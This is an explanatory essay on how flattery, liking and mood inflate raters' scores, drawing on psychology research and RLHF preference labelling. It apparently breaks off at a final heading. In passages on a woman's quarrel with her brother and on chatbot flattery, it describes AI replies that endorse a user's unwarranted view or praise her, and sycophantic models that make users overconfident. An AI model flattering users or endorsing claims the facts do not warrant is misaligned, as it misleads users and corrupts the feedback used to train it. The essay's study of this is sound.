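# Flattery, mood and liking in rater judgment: when a pleased rater's approval shows quality and when it distorts

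## What a rating is meant to show, and how feeling enters it

A rater scores or compares responses: a student evaluating a course, a manager reviewing an employee, a client grading an adviser, or somebody choosing the better of two answers from an AI model. Institutions use the scores as a proxy for quality when they promote an employee, drop a course or train the next AI model to produce more of what raters liked. But *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) reviews a large body of research in which feelings swayed judgments, including feelings unrelated to the thing judged. A response may earn a better score than it deserves because it flatters the rater or because the rater is in a good mood.

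Whether a pleased rater's extra points are an error depends on what the rating was for. An audience's delight largely determines whether a joke is funny, but a diagnosis is no more likely to be correct because it pleases the patient.

### Two roles for approval

Whether a patient has appendicitis doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the doctor's diagnosis. Approval of the diagnosis is useful only as evidence that it is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the approver can judge. A second surgeon's agreement gives some reason to believe the diagnosis, while the patient's relief at hearing that it is nothing serious gives almost none.

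Approval plays a different role when the thing being rated is a joke. Levinson (1998), in *Humour*, suggests that something is humorous if it is disposed to amuse appropriate people through their grasping it, and "not for ulterior reasons". If such people laugh for that reason, there is no further fact, comparable to the state of the appendix, that they could all be wrong about. Comforting words are similar, since words that would leave distressed people just as distressed as before are not comforting, however well composed they are.

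Philosophers call qualities of this sort response-dependent, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. Such a quality consists in the response that suitable people would have under suitable conditions. A joke can therefore be funny before anyone has heard it, and people who have heard it may misjudge it because they were distracted or drunk. A rater's score can also differ from her response, as when she gives five stars out of politeness to a reply that did nothing for her.

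Yates's survey *Response-Dependence* (2008) explains the idea by comparing shape with colour. Square things look square, and red things look red, to normal people in normal conditions. But an object looks square because it is square, whereas on the response-dependent view of colour, an object is red because it would look red to such people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* traces the contrast to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts, but disagree about whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. High scores and good responses can likewise go together for years, and nobody needs to ask which explains which until something other than better responses starts to raise the scores.

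Normal conditions are those under which a person's response may determine what the quality is. For colour, the encyclopedia's list, which follows the philosopher Crispin Wright, includes good light, an object in full view and not too far away, and an attentive observer with normal sight. Someone who calls a tomato black under a green lamp is mistaken, even if colour does depend on how things look. For a joke, the conditions would presumably include hearing all of it and knowing the language.

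Yates explains that normal conditions can't be defined as whatever conditions lead to the correct verdict, because every quality, even squareness, would then count as response-dependent. An employer who treats a rater's approval as decisive "whenever the rater is judging well" makes the same empty claim. Wright's problem of the chameleon raises another difficulty, which is that setting up normal conditions can change the thing being judged. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room, and when someone turns on the light to judge its colour properly, it turns green. Judging comfort can involve a similar problem. If a researcher waits until a distressed person is calm enough to give a considered verdict on a reply, the distress the reply was meant to ease may have gone. So the conditions that suit judging advice need not suit judging comfort. Philosophers also disagree about whose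 responses should count.

### How developers collect preference labels

AI developers gather approval on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes its simplest form in four steps:

1. Raters, whom this field usually calls annotators, rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
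2. If several raters ranked the same output, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority.
3. The developers use the results to train a reward model, which assigns a score to any output.
4. They then use those scores to train the language model itself, so that it becomes likelier to produce high-scoring outputs.

Ratings are commonly collected as preference labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the datasets open to outside analysis typically contain the prompt, the two responses and the choice, often with a time stamp and sometimes with an identifier for the rater. The datasets usually lack any direct measure of the rater's state, what the rater had read earlier, how long the shift had lasted or whether there had been a break. The raters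 are mostly paid workers, often on crowdwork platforms or under contract. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain in such work shifts what raters reward, but they have not yet tested this. Their description of a label as a record of a comparative judgment made in a particular situation holds whether or not strain matters.

The instructions vary too. Coyne contrasts two projects from 2022. At OpenAI, researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and when choosing raters, they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off. At Anthropic, another AI company, researchers mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

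Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can be consistent, so repeating the question will not reveal the mismatch. Treating the labels as measurements of quality assumes that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it and that combining many labels recovers a true signal. Ghafouri and colleagues think these assumptions are plausible when one response is clearly better, but they are much less confident about open-ended judgments, such as those involving emotional support or controversial advice.

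How informative a label is depends on the role of the rater's approval. Coyne recommends looking at the standard behind the question. Whether a medication dose is correct does not depend on what anyone believes, so raters can only supply evidence, and knowledgeable raters supply better evidence. Whether a phrase is offensive does depend on what a community values, but on Coyne's account the individual rater still supplies evidence, in this case about how the community reacts.

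The same holds for comfort when a paid rater does the scoring, because the rater is not the one in distress and the label is at best a good guess about someone who is. Coyne also describes a use of labels in which a representative group of raters has the authority to decide a contested matter, much like a small legislature. This differs from response-dependence, because a vote may settle how a model should handle a political controversy without making the chosen reply true, funny or comforting.

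### The woman and her brother

Suppose a woman refused to lend her brother money, and he has stopped speaking to her. She has drafted an angry message blaming him for telling their mother about the quarrel, although by her own account she told their mother herself. In one request to an AI model, she gives the whole story, including the draft, and says she feels awful tonight. In another, she gives the same story and asks whether to send the message.

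Suppose the same two replies are available each time, and they are equally warm. Reply A says she was right, while Reply B points out that her message blames him for something he did not do.

The warmth that the replies share is acknowledgment, which means letting someone know that their feelings are heard and understandable without judging whether they are right. "It makes sense that his silence hurts" is an acknowledgment. "You were right" is an endorsement, which tells someone that their belief or action is right. A rough test is to imagine that the facts of the quarrel go against her. The acknowledgment would still be true, but the endorsement may not be. Many papers call endorsement "validation" or "affirmation", but "validation" can also mean acknowledgment alone, so using it makes the two easy to confuse.

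Tone will not show it either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that standard software for scoring sentiment may rate a measured therapeutic response and an immediately validating one as equally positive. They propose telling the two apart by measuring how soon the validation comes, how strong it is, and how much of the response it fills before the conversation moves on. Those measures still describe only the form of a reply, so somebody has to check whether it includes a verdict and whether that verdict is warranted.

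An endorsement can be correct. If the woman had good reasons to keep her money, "you were right to refuse" is true. An endorsement is sycophantic when the facts or the merits do not warrant it, which would be the case if Reply A's verdict also covers the draft message.

### Where the good feeling comes from

Suppose the woman feels better as she reads a reply and gives it a high score. The feeling may have come from outside the reply, such as a call from a friend or a glass of good wine. It may have come from something in the reply that is irrelevant to her question, such as a compliment on her prose. Or it may have come from something relevant, as when she asks whether to send the message and is relieved to learn in time that it contains a false accusation.

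Psychologists use "affect" as a general word for feelings, including emotions and moods (diffuse, lasting feelings that are not about anything in particular). They usually divide it into two categories. Integral affect comes from the thing being judged, while incidental affect is present during the judgment but has some other cause. Västfjäll and colleagues give the example of a person holding an ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker asks them to help a starving child. The pleasant feeling from the sunshine is incidental, and the feeling that the child's photograph evokes is integral.

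This distinction classifies feelings by cause, but people tend to treat it as a claim about relevance. Västfjäll and colleagues give integral affect more weight in their scheme because it "by definition, is a relevant source of affect". *Effects of Regulatory Focus and Emotions on Information Preferences*, which reports experiments on how emotions steer people's choice of information, takes the same step when it summarizes the theory that people use their feelings as information. In that summary, feelings that the target evokes give valid signals, and feelings from other sources can mislead.

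For many choices the step is harmless. A person picking a biscuit wants to know which one they like, and the pleasure each one gives is a fair guide. Västfjäll and colleagues also make the more modest claim that integral affect is often a good proxy for preferences. The step becomes a problem when the judgment is about something other than the judge's own liking. If a response praises the rater, the pleasant feeling is integral by the definition, because the response caused it, but it may still be worthless as a sign that a diagnosis is correct or a plan is sound.

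Flattery belongs here. It is praise of the recipient, given in order to be liked or to gain something, and it causes the same problem whether or not it is true. Even if the woman writes beautifully, that has no bearing on whether her brother did what she accuses him of.

The two-way division also encourages the wrong remedy. In experiments that Västfjäll and colleagues review, people who noticed that their mood had an unrelated cause, such as the rain, stopped letting it affect their judgments. A flattered rater who asks where the good feeling comes from will correctly conclude that it comes from the reply, and so will see no reason to discount it. It is more useful to ask which feature of the reply produced the feeling and whether that feature matters to the task.

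An irrelevant feature can also raise a score without affecting the rater's feelings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including that longer answers look more helpful and that raters sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. A long answer can look thorough without pleasing the rater. As with flattery, the cause is in the response itself, so removing outside influences on the rater would not correct the error.

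### The same high score in two requests

No feature is relevant or irrelevant by itself, as the woman's two requests show. Suppose she rates the replies herself and gives Reply A the top score both times.

When she has written only that she feels awful tonight, feeling better is a large part of what she came for. If Reply A comforted her, her score is close to a direct measure of its quality, provided she read it properly, she was not just being polite, and the friend had not just called. Her preference for A over B is harder to interpret, because the two replies are equally warm. Perhaps a correction to a draft was the wrong thing to offer at that hour, which would be a real fault in B as comfort. Or perhaps she enjoyed hearing that she was right, and acknowledgment alone would have comforted her just as well. It is debatable whether that kind of relief should count in full, but she was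 at least responding to what she had asked for.

When she has asked whether to send the message, her top score for A shows little more than that the reply pleased her. Whether she should send it depends on whether its accusation is true and on how it will affect her and her brother, and her pleasure doesn't settle either question. The correction in B is the most useful sentence in either reply. If she marks B down because the correction stung, her score goes against the quality it was supposed to measure. She might instead be grateful for the correction, as many people would be, and then her score would match B's quality. Her approval was more than evidence of quality in the first request, but here it is only evidence, and poor evidence, because Reply A gives her a reason to feel good that is unrelated to whether the message is fit to send.

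The two comparisons look almost alike in a dataset. Each has a prompt, Reply A, Reply B and a mark showing that the rater preferred A. A reader can tell from the prompts which one asks for comfort and which asks for advice, but neither record shows whether the rater chose A because its verdict pleased her, because B's correction annoyed her, or because she decided after consideration that A answered her better. A reward model trained to predict such marks has only these records to learn from.

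## How flattery and liking raise a rater's scores

The social psychologist Edward E. Jones examined why people favour those who please them in his book *Ingratiation* (1964). He defined ingratiation as behaviour "illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" in their opinion of one's personal qualities, and he described several tactics.

One ingratiation tactic is praise, which usually exaggerates the person's good qualities and leaves out the bad ones. Jones thought praise worked best when it was about qualities people doubted in themselves. A careful flatterer might first concede a weakness the person already knows about, so that the compliment that follows looks less like flattery. Another tactic is agreement. Jones thought that coming round to someone's opinion worked better than sharing it from the start, and that agreement pleases people most when they want something to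 be true but aren't sure it is. Ingratiators also do favours and present themselves as the kind of person their target admires.

Reply A agrees with the woman on such a point by telling her that she was right about her brother. This could please her in the same way even if nobody intended it to. *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior*, a study of behaviour at work, describes ingratiation as strategic but not necessarily insincere.

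### From praise to a higher score

Suppose a manager has reorganized her department, and an employee tells her it was the best decision she has made. A month later, she rates his judgment, written reports and overall performance in his annual review. The compliment could raise his scores in more than one way.

A manager may want an employee's compliment about her reorganization to be true. Rogers, Sezer and Klein, in *Too Naïve to Lead* (2023), explain that flattery fits the favourable picture most people already have of themselves, so they often don't question the flatterer's motives. If the employee's latest report concludes that the reorganization saved money, she may check its figures less carefully than if it had concluded the opposite, and so give the report a better mark than it deserves.

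She may also like him in return. Jones held that it is hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of you. Rogers and colleagues add that flattery makes people feel indebted, so they try to reciprocate with favourable treatment. Feeling indebted isn't quite the same as liking, because a manager can feel indebted to someone whose company she doesn't enjoy. Either feeling can raise every score on the form, including scores for work unrelated to the reorganization.

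Or she may credit him with good judgment because he has noticed something she believes is true. Chatbots seem to benefit from this too. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers a preprint in which participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Giving people credit for agreeing with you is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that the employee is a good judge, who gets such questions right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who gets them right half the time. She is 80% sure that the reorganization was a good decision. A good judge would approve of it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a poor judge with probability 0.5. His approval should raise her confidence that he is a good judge from 50% to about 60%.

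But her 80% estimate may be wishful thinking. If the evidence supports only 50%, good and poor judges are equally likely to approve, so she learns nothing about his judgment from his approval. She also learns nothing if he would have praised any reorganization.

Flattery can make a rater like the flatterer more without changing the rater's decision. In *To flatter the jury*, mock jurors read about a criminal case and watched actors give the closing arguments. The researchers varied how much the defence attorney ingratiated himself with the jury, from not at all to a great deal. Jurors who saw more ingratiation rated him as more likeable, attractive, trustworthy and credible, but less confident. The ingratiation had no significant direct effect on their ratings of the defendant's guilt.

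The attorney's ingratiation affected guilt ratings indirectly, by changing how jurors saw him. Jurors gave lower guilt ratings when they found him attractive, trustworthy and confident. Ingratiation made him seem more trustworthy but less confident, so these effects partly offset each other. It also made him seem more likeable, but likeability was not one of the traits through which it influenced the verdict.

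### How large the effect is

Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. One would expect this difference if raters know something about the work itself, because a compliment gives them a reason to like the flatterer but adds little to what they know about the flatterer's work.

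An experiment by Godfrey, Jones and Lord (1986) shows the same difference on a small scale. Fifty pairs of students who didn't know each other had two 20-minute conversations a week apart. Before the second conversation, the researchers told one member of each pair either to make the other like them or to come across as extremely competent. Partners rated the students who tried to be likeable as more likeable after the second conversation, up from 6.55 to 7.35 on a ten-point scale, but hardly changed their competence ratings, which went from 5.85 to 5.80. The students who tried to look competent gained only 0.2 points for competence, which the researchers did not count as a real increase, and their likeability fell from 5.85 to 5.15.

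A compliment can also raise the tip a customer leaves. In Seiter (2007), two waitresses in Utah served 94 parties of two and complimented some of them on their choice of dish. Those diners left tips averaging 18.94% of the bill, compared with 16.41% from the others, an increase of about 15%. A tip is supposed to reward good service, and some people would count a pleasant remark as part of that, although the remark didn't make the food arrive any faster.

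Later meta-analyses mostly cover job interviews and performance reviews. Their subject is often impression management, which means any attempt to control how one appears to others. Researchers usually divide it into other-focused tactics, such as flattery, and self-focused tactics, such as talking up one's achievements. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) summarizes three earlier analyses, by Higgins and colleagues (2003), Barrick and colleagues (2009) and Levashina and colleagues (2014).

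| Meta-analysis | Tactic and setting | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | Ingratiation, laboratory studies | 0.33 |
| Higgins and colleagues | Ingratiation, field studies | 0.21 |
| Barrick and colleagues | Impression management, interviews | 0.47 |
| Barrick and colleagues | Impression management, job performance | 0.15 |
| Levashina and colleagues | Other-focused tactics, structured interviews | 0.13 |
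| Levashina and colleagues | Self-promotion, structured interviews | 0.26 |

The largest figure, 0.47, is for impression management, which includes self-promotion as well as flattery. The figures closest to flattery alone range from 0.13 to 0.33. With a correlation of 0.21, an employee who ingratiates one standard deviation more than average would receive a rating about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. If a firm's ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, that is 0.17 points. This would seldom turn a poor review into a good one, but it could decide which of two similar candidates gets a promotion.

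Even that figure may not be an effect of flattery. In a field study, employees choose how much to flatter, and those who get on well with their manager may both pay more compliments and do better work. Good ratings could also lead employees to pay more compliments. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides who flatters, which rules out these explanations. But Peck and Levashina argue that an interviewer who is accountable for a bad hire will concentrate more on the candidate's answers than a participant in an experiment, who loses nothing by choosing someone charming but incompetent.

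Their own results fit this, since impression management had a somewhat stronger effect on interview ratings in the laboratory than in the field. Higgins and colleagues found the same for ingratiation. But Barrick and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation in the field (0.36 against 0.30), a difference they did not consider significant.

Peck and Levashina found that self-focused tactics worked better in interviews, while other-focused ones worked better in performance reviews. They had predicted this because an interviewer knows little about a candidate and may accept the candidate's own account. A supervisor has seen the employee's work for months and is harder to impress with boasts, but can still come to like the person. Knowing the work well therefore seems to protect a rater much more against exaggerated claims about it than against flattery.

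### When the rater sees through it

Gordon found that the effect also depended on how transparent the ingratiation was. Two other studies suggest why. Treadway and colleagues (2007) found that the more a supervisor noticed an employee's ingratiation, the lower the supervisor rated the employee's dealings with others. Turnley and Bolino (2001) had 171 students in four-person project teams assess one another. When students who were good at monitoring how they came across used ingratiation, their teammates saw them as likeable and competent. Teammates were more likely to see less skilled students as sycophants the more those students used it.

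The direction of cause is uncertain in both studies. A supervisor may read compliments from an employee they already dislike as sucking up, and accept the same words from a favourite as ordinary friendliness.

Chan and Sengupta (2010), in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, tested flattery that hardly anyone could take as sincere. They gave participants a department store leaflet that praised the reader's sense of fashion, although nobody at the store had met the readers and it obviously wanted their money. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where both authors worked, some participants had only five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others had unlimited time. The hurried participants rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably.

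The proposed explanation is that flattery immediately creates a good impression (an implicit attitude), which people correct for in the opinion they state (an explicit attitude) if they have time to think. In this account, the good impression survives the correction and can come back later. In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that had not flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later.

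In a further experiment, participants learned about the store's drawbacks, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. Their explicit attitudes got worse, but their implicit ones did not. Participants who had first written about one of their own good qualities were less susceptible to the flattery. This supports the idea that flattery works partly by satisfying people's wish to think well of themselves, which the writing would already have satisfied.

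The coupon result is the most relevant to ratings, because many raters give their scores some time after the flattery. A manager might discount a compliment when she hears it but remember only a good impression of the employee at the end of the year. This goes well beyond what Chan and Sengupta tested, since they measured the effect on coupons after three days. Their samples may also have been small. According to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, one of the studies used 55 students. If the coupon experiment was about that size, chance alone could produce a gap as wide as 54% to 80% roughly once in thirty tries.

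Recognizing flattery seems to reduce its effect without removing it. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received feedback from faces on a screen. They recognized the flattery and liked the faces that gave sincere praise best, but they still preferred the flattering faces to those in a control condition and rated their feedback as more reliable. The preference for sincere praise over flattery was weaker in participants who scored higher on a measure of praise-seeking (correlation −0.42), so recognizing flattery may reduce its effect least in the people who most want praise.

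### The person praised and the people watching

Colleagues who heard the employee praise the manager's reorganization are likely to think less of the praise than she did. Vonk (2002) found that targets of flattery judged the flatterer more favourably than observers did. Rogers and colleagues draw on this work to explain that observers get none of the compliment's psychological benefits and are more likely to think the flatterer has cynical motives.

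The same gap appears in hiring. In Peck and Levashina's meta-analysis, impression management had a stronger effect on ratings when its target did the rating than when an observer did. They had started with two opposite predictions. Interviewers who have to ask questions, keep the conversation going and score the answers may be too busy to separate charm from competence, so a silent observer should rate more fairly. Alternatively, active listening might keep interviewers more alert to charm than observers are. The result favours the first prediction, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from flattered feelings and how much from overload, because the targeted interviewer is usually also busier than the observer.

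Observers don't always react coldly to flattery aimed at someone else. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, asked 63 Italian students to read a speech by an invented candidate for student representative. The candidate said he had always valued the students of the readers' own department in one version and philosophy students in another, while a third version had no compliment. Readers liked him best when he praised their own department and least when he praised nobody. His score when he praised philosophy students fell in between and did not differ significantly from either of the others.

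In a second experiment, Cavazza and Guidetti recruited 175 students and discarded the answers of 41 who could not remember which group the candidate had addressed. This time he was running for political office and spoke to either students or farmers. The students who read his remarks thought better of him when he praised his audience, whichever group it was. Suspicion of his motives did not explain the results. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that flattered readers like the candidate back, while those who see him praise another group infer that he is probably kind.

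HKUST (2016) describes later experiments in which Chan and Sengupta had people watch a salesperson flatter somebody else. The observers came to dislike both the flatterer and the person who received the praise, even when they thought the praise was sincere. Envy seems to have been the cause. The dislike showed up only in implicit reactions, so the observers' considered opinions might have looked fair.

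These results may differ because the observers stood in different relations to the person praised. A student is hardly affected when a politician compliments farmers, but a shopper who hears that the next customer has wonderful taste may feel worse about her own. People who work with a flattered manager have even more to lose, because the flatterer may get a promotion they wanted. In experiments with a total of 4,612 people, Rogers and colleagues found that observers often thought leaders who granted favours to flatterers were naïve, and that such favours damaged the leaders' reputation for competence.

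The gap between a flattered rater's score and an observer's doesn't measure the flattered rater's error, because the observer can be wrong too. If a manager gives her employee 8 out of 10 and a colleague gives him 5, the manager may have overrated him because he flattered her, the colleague may have underrated him out of envy or cynicism, or both. The colleague's score can still serve as a check on the manager's.

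### Flattery from a computer

One usual reason to discount flattery is that the flatterer stands to gain from it, but a computer has nothing obvious to gain. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a shared task. According to *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese study of computer messages, each participant thought of an animal and answered yes-or-no questions until the computer guessed it. Some participants received praise they believed was sincere, some received flattery they knew was unrelated to what they had done, and some received generic feedback.

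Even so, the flattered participants reported feeling better and performing better than those who received generic feedback, and they rated both the interaction and the computer more favourably. Their responses resembled those of participants who received sincere praise. But each group had only about 14 people, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between flattery and sincere praise only if it was very large, about one standard deviation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that empty praise raises ratings than that it raises them as much as sincere praise does.

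Later attempts had mixed results. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* mentions a study by Lee in which flattery improved people's overall impression of the computer and their evaluation of its performance. It also mentions one by Johnson, Gardner and colleagues, in which only participants with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from other people. In the Japanese study, 60 people played a similar guessing game. The flattering computer made users calmer and more relaxed, but they did not value it especially highly and were no more willing to accept its requests. They liked the other computers more than one that criticized them.

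Current AI models can praise a user's actual draft or decision, which makes their flattery more specific than the praise in a guessing game. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a paper on how to measure excessive praise by language models, cites research suggesting that users generally don't see AI praise as strategically motivated, even though companies sell these models. If that is right, people rating a model's replies lack suspicion of the flatterer's motive, one of the main defences that observers of an office flatterer have. Flattery can also affect more than the rating. In Cheng (2025), people who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right.

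### Whether liking is a bias

In a 2013 meta-analysis, Sutton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between how much raters liked people and how highly they rated those people's performance. This figure is an estimate of what the correlation would be without random measurement error. A correlation that high means liking and performance ratings share about 59% of their variance. An association this strong can make liking look like contamination that should be removed from ratings.

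Yet Sutton and colleagues argued that part of the correlation reflects real performance. People tend to like colleagues who do their work well and meet deadlines, so a manager who likes such an employee and rates him highly may be rating him accurately. The correlation alone can't show whether a high rating reflects good work or a manager's liking for someone who supports the same football team.

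Lefkowitz (2000), in *The role of interpersonal affective regard in supervisory performance ratings*, complained that most researchers assumed liking was a source of bias. His review found that supervisors who liked a subordinate tended to give higher and less accurate ratings and were less inclined to punish poor work. They also showed more halo, the tendency for a good overall impression to raise the scores for separate qualities. But these findings did not establish what caused what, so Lefkowitz proposed a causal model with 10 constructs and 17 paths between them. He classed each direct effect as a valid influence, a source of bias, or one or the other depending on the circumstances.

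The football team and the met deadlines are easy to classify, but how to classify a friendly manner depends on the job. Friendliness towards visitors is part of a receptionist's work, and a manager who enjoys it has some evidence of how visitors feel. For an accountant whose job is to find errors, friendliness is little evidence of whether the accounts are right. The receptionist's friendliness should still be judged by how visitors respond, since someone who is charming to the boss may be short with them.

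An invented example shows why removing liking altogether is a poor solution. Suppose a firm could measure the quality of each employee's work (Q), how much the employee flatters the manager (F), how much the manager likes the employee (L) and the rating the manager gives (R). One unit of each is one standard deviation. Flatterers are neither better nor worse at their jobs than anyone else, so Q and F are independent. The relations are:

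L = 0.6Q + 0.3F + other causes of liking

R = 0.5Q + 0.4L + other causes of the rating

The other causes are independent of quality, flattery and one another. A one-unit increase in quality raises the rating by 0.5 directly, and by another 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 because managers like people who do good work, for a total of 0.74. A one-unit increase in flattery raises the rating only through liking, by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which is about a sixth of the total effect of quality.

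The correlation between liking and rating in this firm would be 0.70, with 0.40 coming from the effect of liking on the rating and 0.30 from good work increasing both. The 0.70 is not far below the figure Sutton and colleagues found, although flattery plays only a minor part here. A high correlation between liking and ratings can therefore occur even when flattery distorts ratings very little.

Suppose the firm holds liking constant by subtracting 0.4L from every rating, which leaves 0.5Q and the other causes of the rating. This removes the effect of flattery, but it also reduces the effect of quality from 0.74 to 0.50, because it removes the liking that employees earned through good work. The adjusted score is a worse guide to quality than the original, with a correlation of 0.65 instead of 0.74.

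A real firm would probably do even worse, since it would not know that the right number was 0.4. If it estimated the number by comparing ratings with liking alone, it would get 0.70, of which 0.30 is due to quality. Subtracting 0.7L leaves 0.32Q − 0.09F, so the firm would now penalize flatterers, and its scores would reflect quality less than half as strongly as before.

| Score | Effect of one unit of quality | Effect of one unit of flattery | Correlation with quality |
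|---|---|---|---|
| Original rating | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Rating minus 0.4L | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Rating minus 0.7L | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0.45 |
| Rating minus 0.12F | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last row subtracts only the effect of flattery. This hardly improves the correlation, because flattery accounts for less than 2% of the variation in this firm's ratings. But flattery can still matter for individual employees. Someone who flatters three standard deviations more than average gains 0.36, about as much as they would gain from doing work half a standard deviation better. The other causes of liking, such as the football team, account for more of the variation than flattery does, and a one-standard-deviation difference in them moves the rating by about 0.30.

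The numbers would change with different assumptions. If better workers flattered less, for example, the original ratings would track quality less well than they do here. But whenever good work makes people more likeable, subtracting liking will remove some of the credit for that work. To correct for flattery alone, the firm would need to measure flattery directly, perhaps by counting the compliments in employees' messages to their manager.

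## How mood enters a judgment, and how strong the effect is

The manager might write her employee's review just after hearing that her daughter passed an exam. The employee did nothing to cause her good mood, but he may still benefit from it. Experiments in the early 1980s suggested that moods could change people's judgments a great deal. Later studies with many more participants found much smaller effects, at least on the judgment psychologists have tested most, how satisfied people are with their lives.

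### Mistaking a mood for an opinion

In *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, Schwarz (2010) explains how a mood could affect an unrelated judgment. Suppose someone asks a manager how good her employee's work is. She asks herself how she feels about the work instead of reviewing everything he did that year, and takes a good feeling as her answer. People are more sensitive to their feelings than to where those feelings come from, and they tend to assume that a feeling is about whatever they are thinking of at the time. The manager will stop relying on the feeling if she believes something else caused it, even if she is wrong.

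This last step explains something that puzzled the psychologist Gerald Clore, who developed the theory with Schwarz. Earlier experiments had shown that people like someone more if they are feeling good when they meet, even if that person did nothing to cause the feeling. Clore wondered why we "don't all end up falling in love with the paymaster". Presumably we don't because we know that the pleasure comes from the money.

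Moods are easier to misread than emotions. Schwarz and Clore, in *Mood as Information* (2003), point out that we are angry "about" something but "in" a bad mood. A manager who is angry about a parking fine knows the fine caused her anger, so she is unlikely to mistake it for an opinion of her employee. Her anger may affect her review of him more once it has faded into irritability and she has stopped thinking about the fine.

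A good mood can lower a score. People who feel happy after reading a sad story, for example, may conclude that it failed as a sad story. A mood, or whatever caused it, can also serve as a standard of comparison. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who sat in a pleasant room rated their lives higher but their own housing lower, perhaps because the room made their dormitories look shabby. In another experiment, people rated a funny film clip higher after a depressing film than after a cheerful one.

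### The experiments of 1983

When Schwarz and Clore began their research, other psychologists had a different explanation of why happy people judge things more favourably. They thought a good mood brings pleasant memories to mind, so a happy person who considers her life will think mostly of its good parts. The two explanations lead to different predictions for people who believe their mood has an irrelevant cause. These people should disregard the mood if they were using it as information, but their belief should make no difference if the mood works through memories.

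The first experiment in Schwarz and Clore (1983), *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, tested this on 61 undergraduates in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The researchers told some students that the room had made earlier participants feel tense and depressed, told others that it had made them feel elated, and told a third group nothing. The students believed the study was about memory for sound. While they waited for a test on piano notes, they described a happy or sad event from their past in detail. They then answered questions about their satisfaction with life.

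Students who had described a sad event were less satisfied than those who had described a happy one, unless they believed that the room depressed people and could blame it for their mood. Sad students who believed this were about as satisfied as students whose mood the researchers had not tried to change. Sad students who believed that the room elated people gave especially low ratings, presumably because they felt sad in spite of it. All of the sad students had just described a sad memory, so their memories can't easily explain these differences. What the happy students had heard about the room made no clear difference to their ratings.

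The second experiment used the weather. An interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 people from the University of Illinois student directory. She called either on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell or on rainy days some time into the next grey spell. When she didn't mention the weather, students called on sunny days rated their satisfaction at 6.57 out of 10 on average, and those called on rainy days at 4.86. When she first asked how the weather was, the rain no longer lowered the ratings. Asking on sunny days made no difference.

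In both experiments, people disregarded a bad mood when they had another explanation for it, but neither experiment showed that they would do the same with a good mood. We therefore can't conclude from them that a pleased rater would correct for a good mood, even when its cause is obvious.

### How mood affects the care a rater takes

Schwarz and Clore first explained this difference by suggesting that people feel mildly good most of the time, so a bad mood is unusual and calls for an explanation. If so, an unexplained bad mood should leave people with less attention for other things. Bless, Bohner, Schwarz and Strack tested this in 1990 by giving happy and sad people either strong or weak arguments to read. The sad readers thought carefully about the arguments and the happy readers did not, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Sinclair (1988) had also found that sad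 moods reduced halo in people's impressions of others.

Schwarz concluded that people also treat their mood as a sign of what sort of situation they are in. In a bad mood they sense that something is wrong and attend to details, while in a good mood they sense that all is well and rely more on what they already know or assume. This would explain why happy people in the 1983 experiments didn't trace their mood to its source, which takes the analytic thinking that a good mood discourages. A speaker's smile or frown can apparently affect people's thinking in the same way.

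A good mood could therefore distort ratings in two ways. Suppose a rater would normally give a strong report 8 out of 10 and a weak one 4. If she mistakes her good mood for an opinion of the reports, she might give them 8.5 and 4.5. Both scores are too high, but the difference between them is still right. If her mood makes her read less carefully, she might instead give them 7 and 6, because she misses some of the strong report's merits and most of the weak one's faults. Asking her which report is better would remove the first error, since she brings the same mood to both, but not the second. She might even choose the weak report if it had a confident summary.

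Schwarz says the finding about happy and sad readers has been replicated frequently. The larger studies of life satisfaction tested whether mood changes people's ratings, not whether it changes how carefully they read, so they aren't evidence for or against it.

### Larger samples, smaller effects

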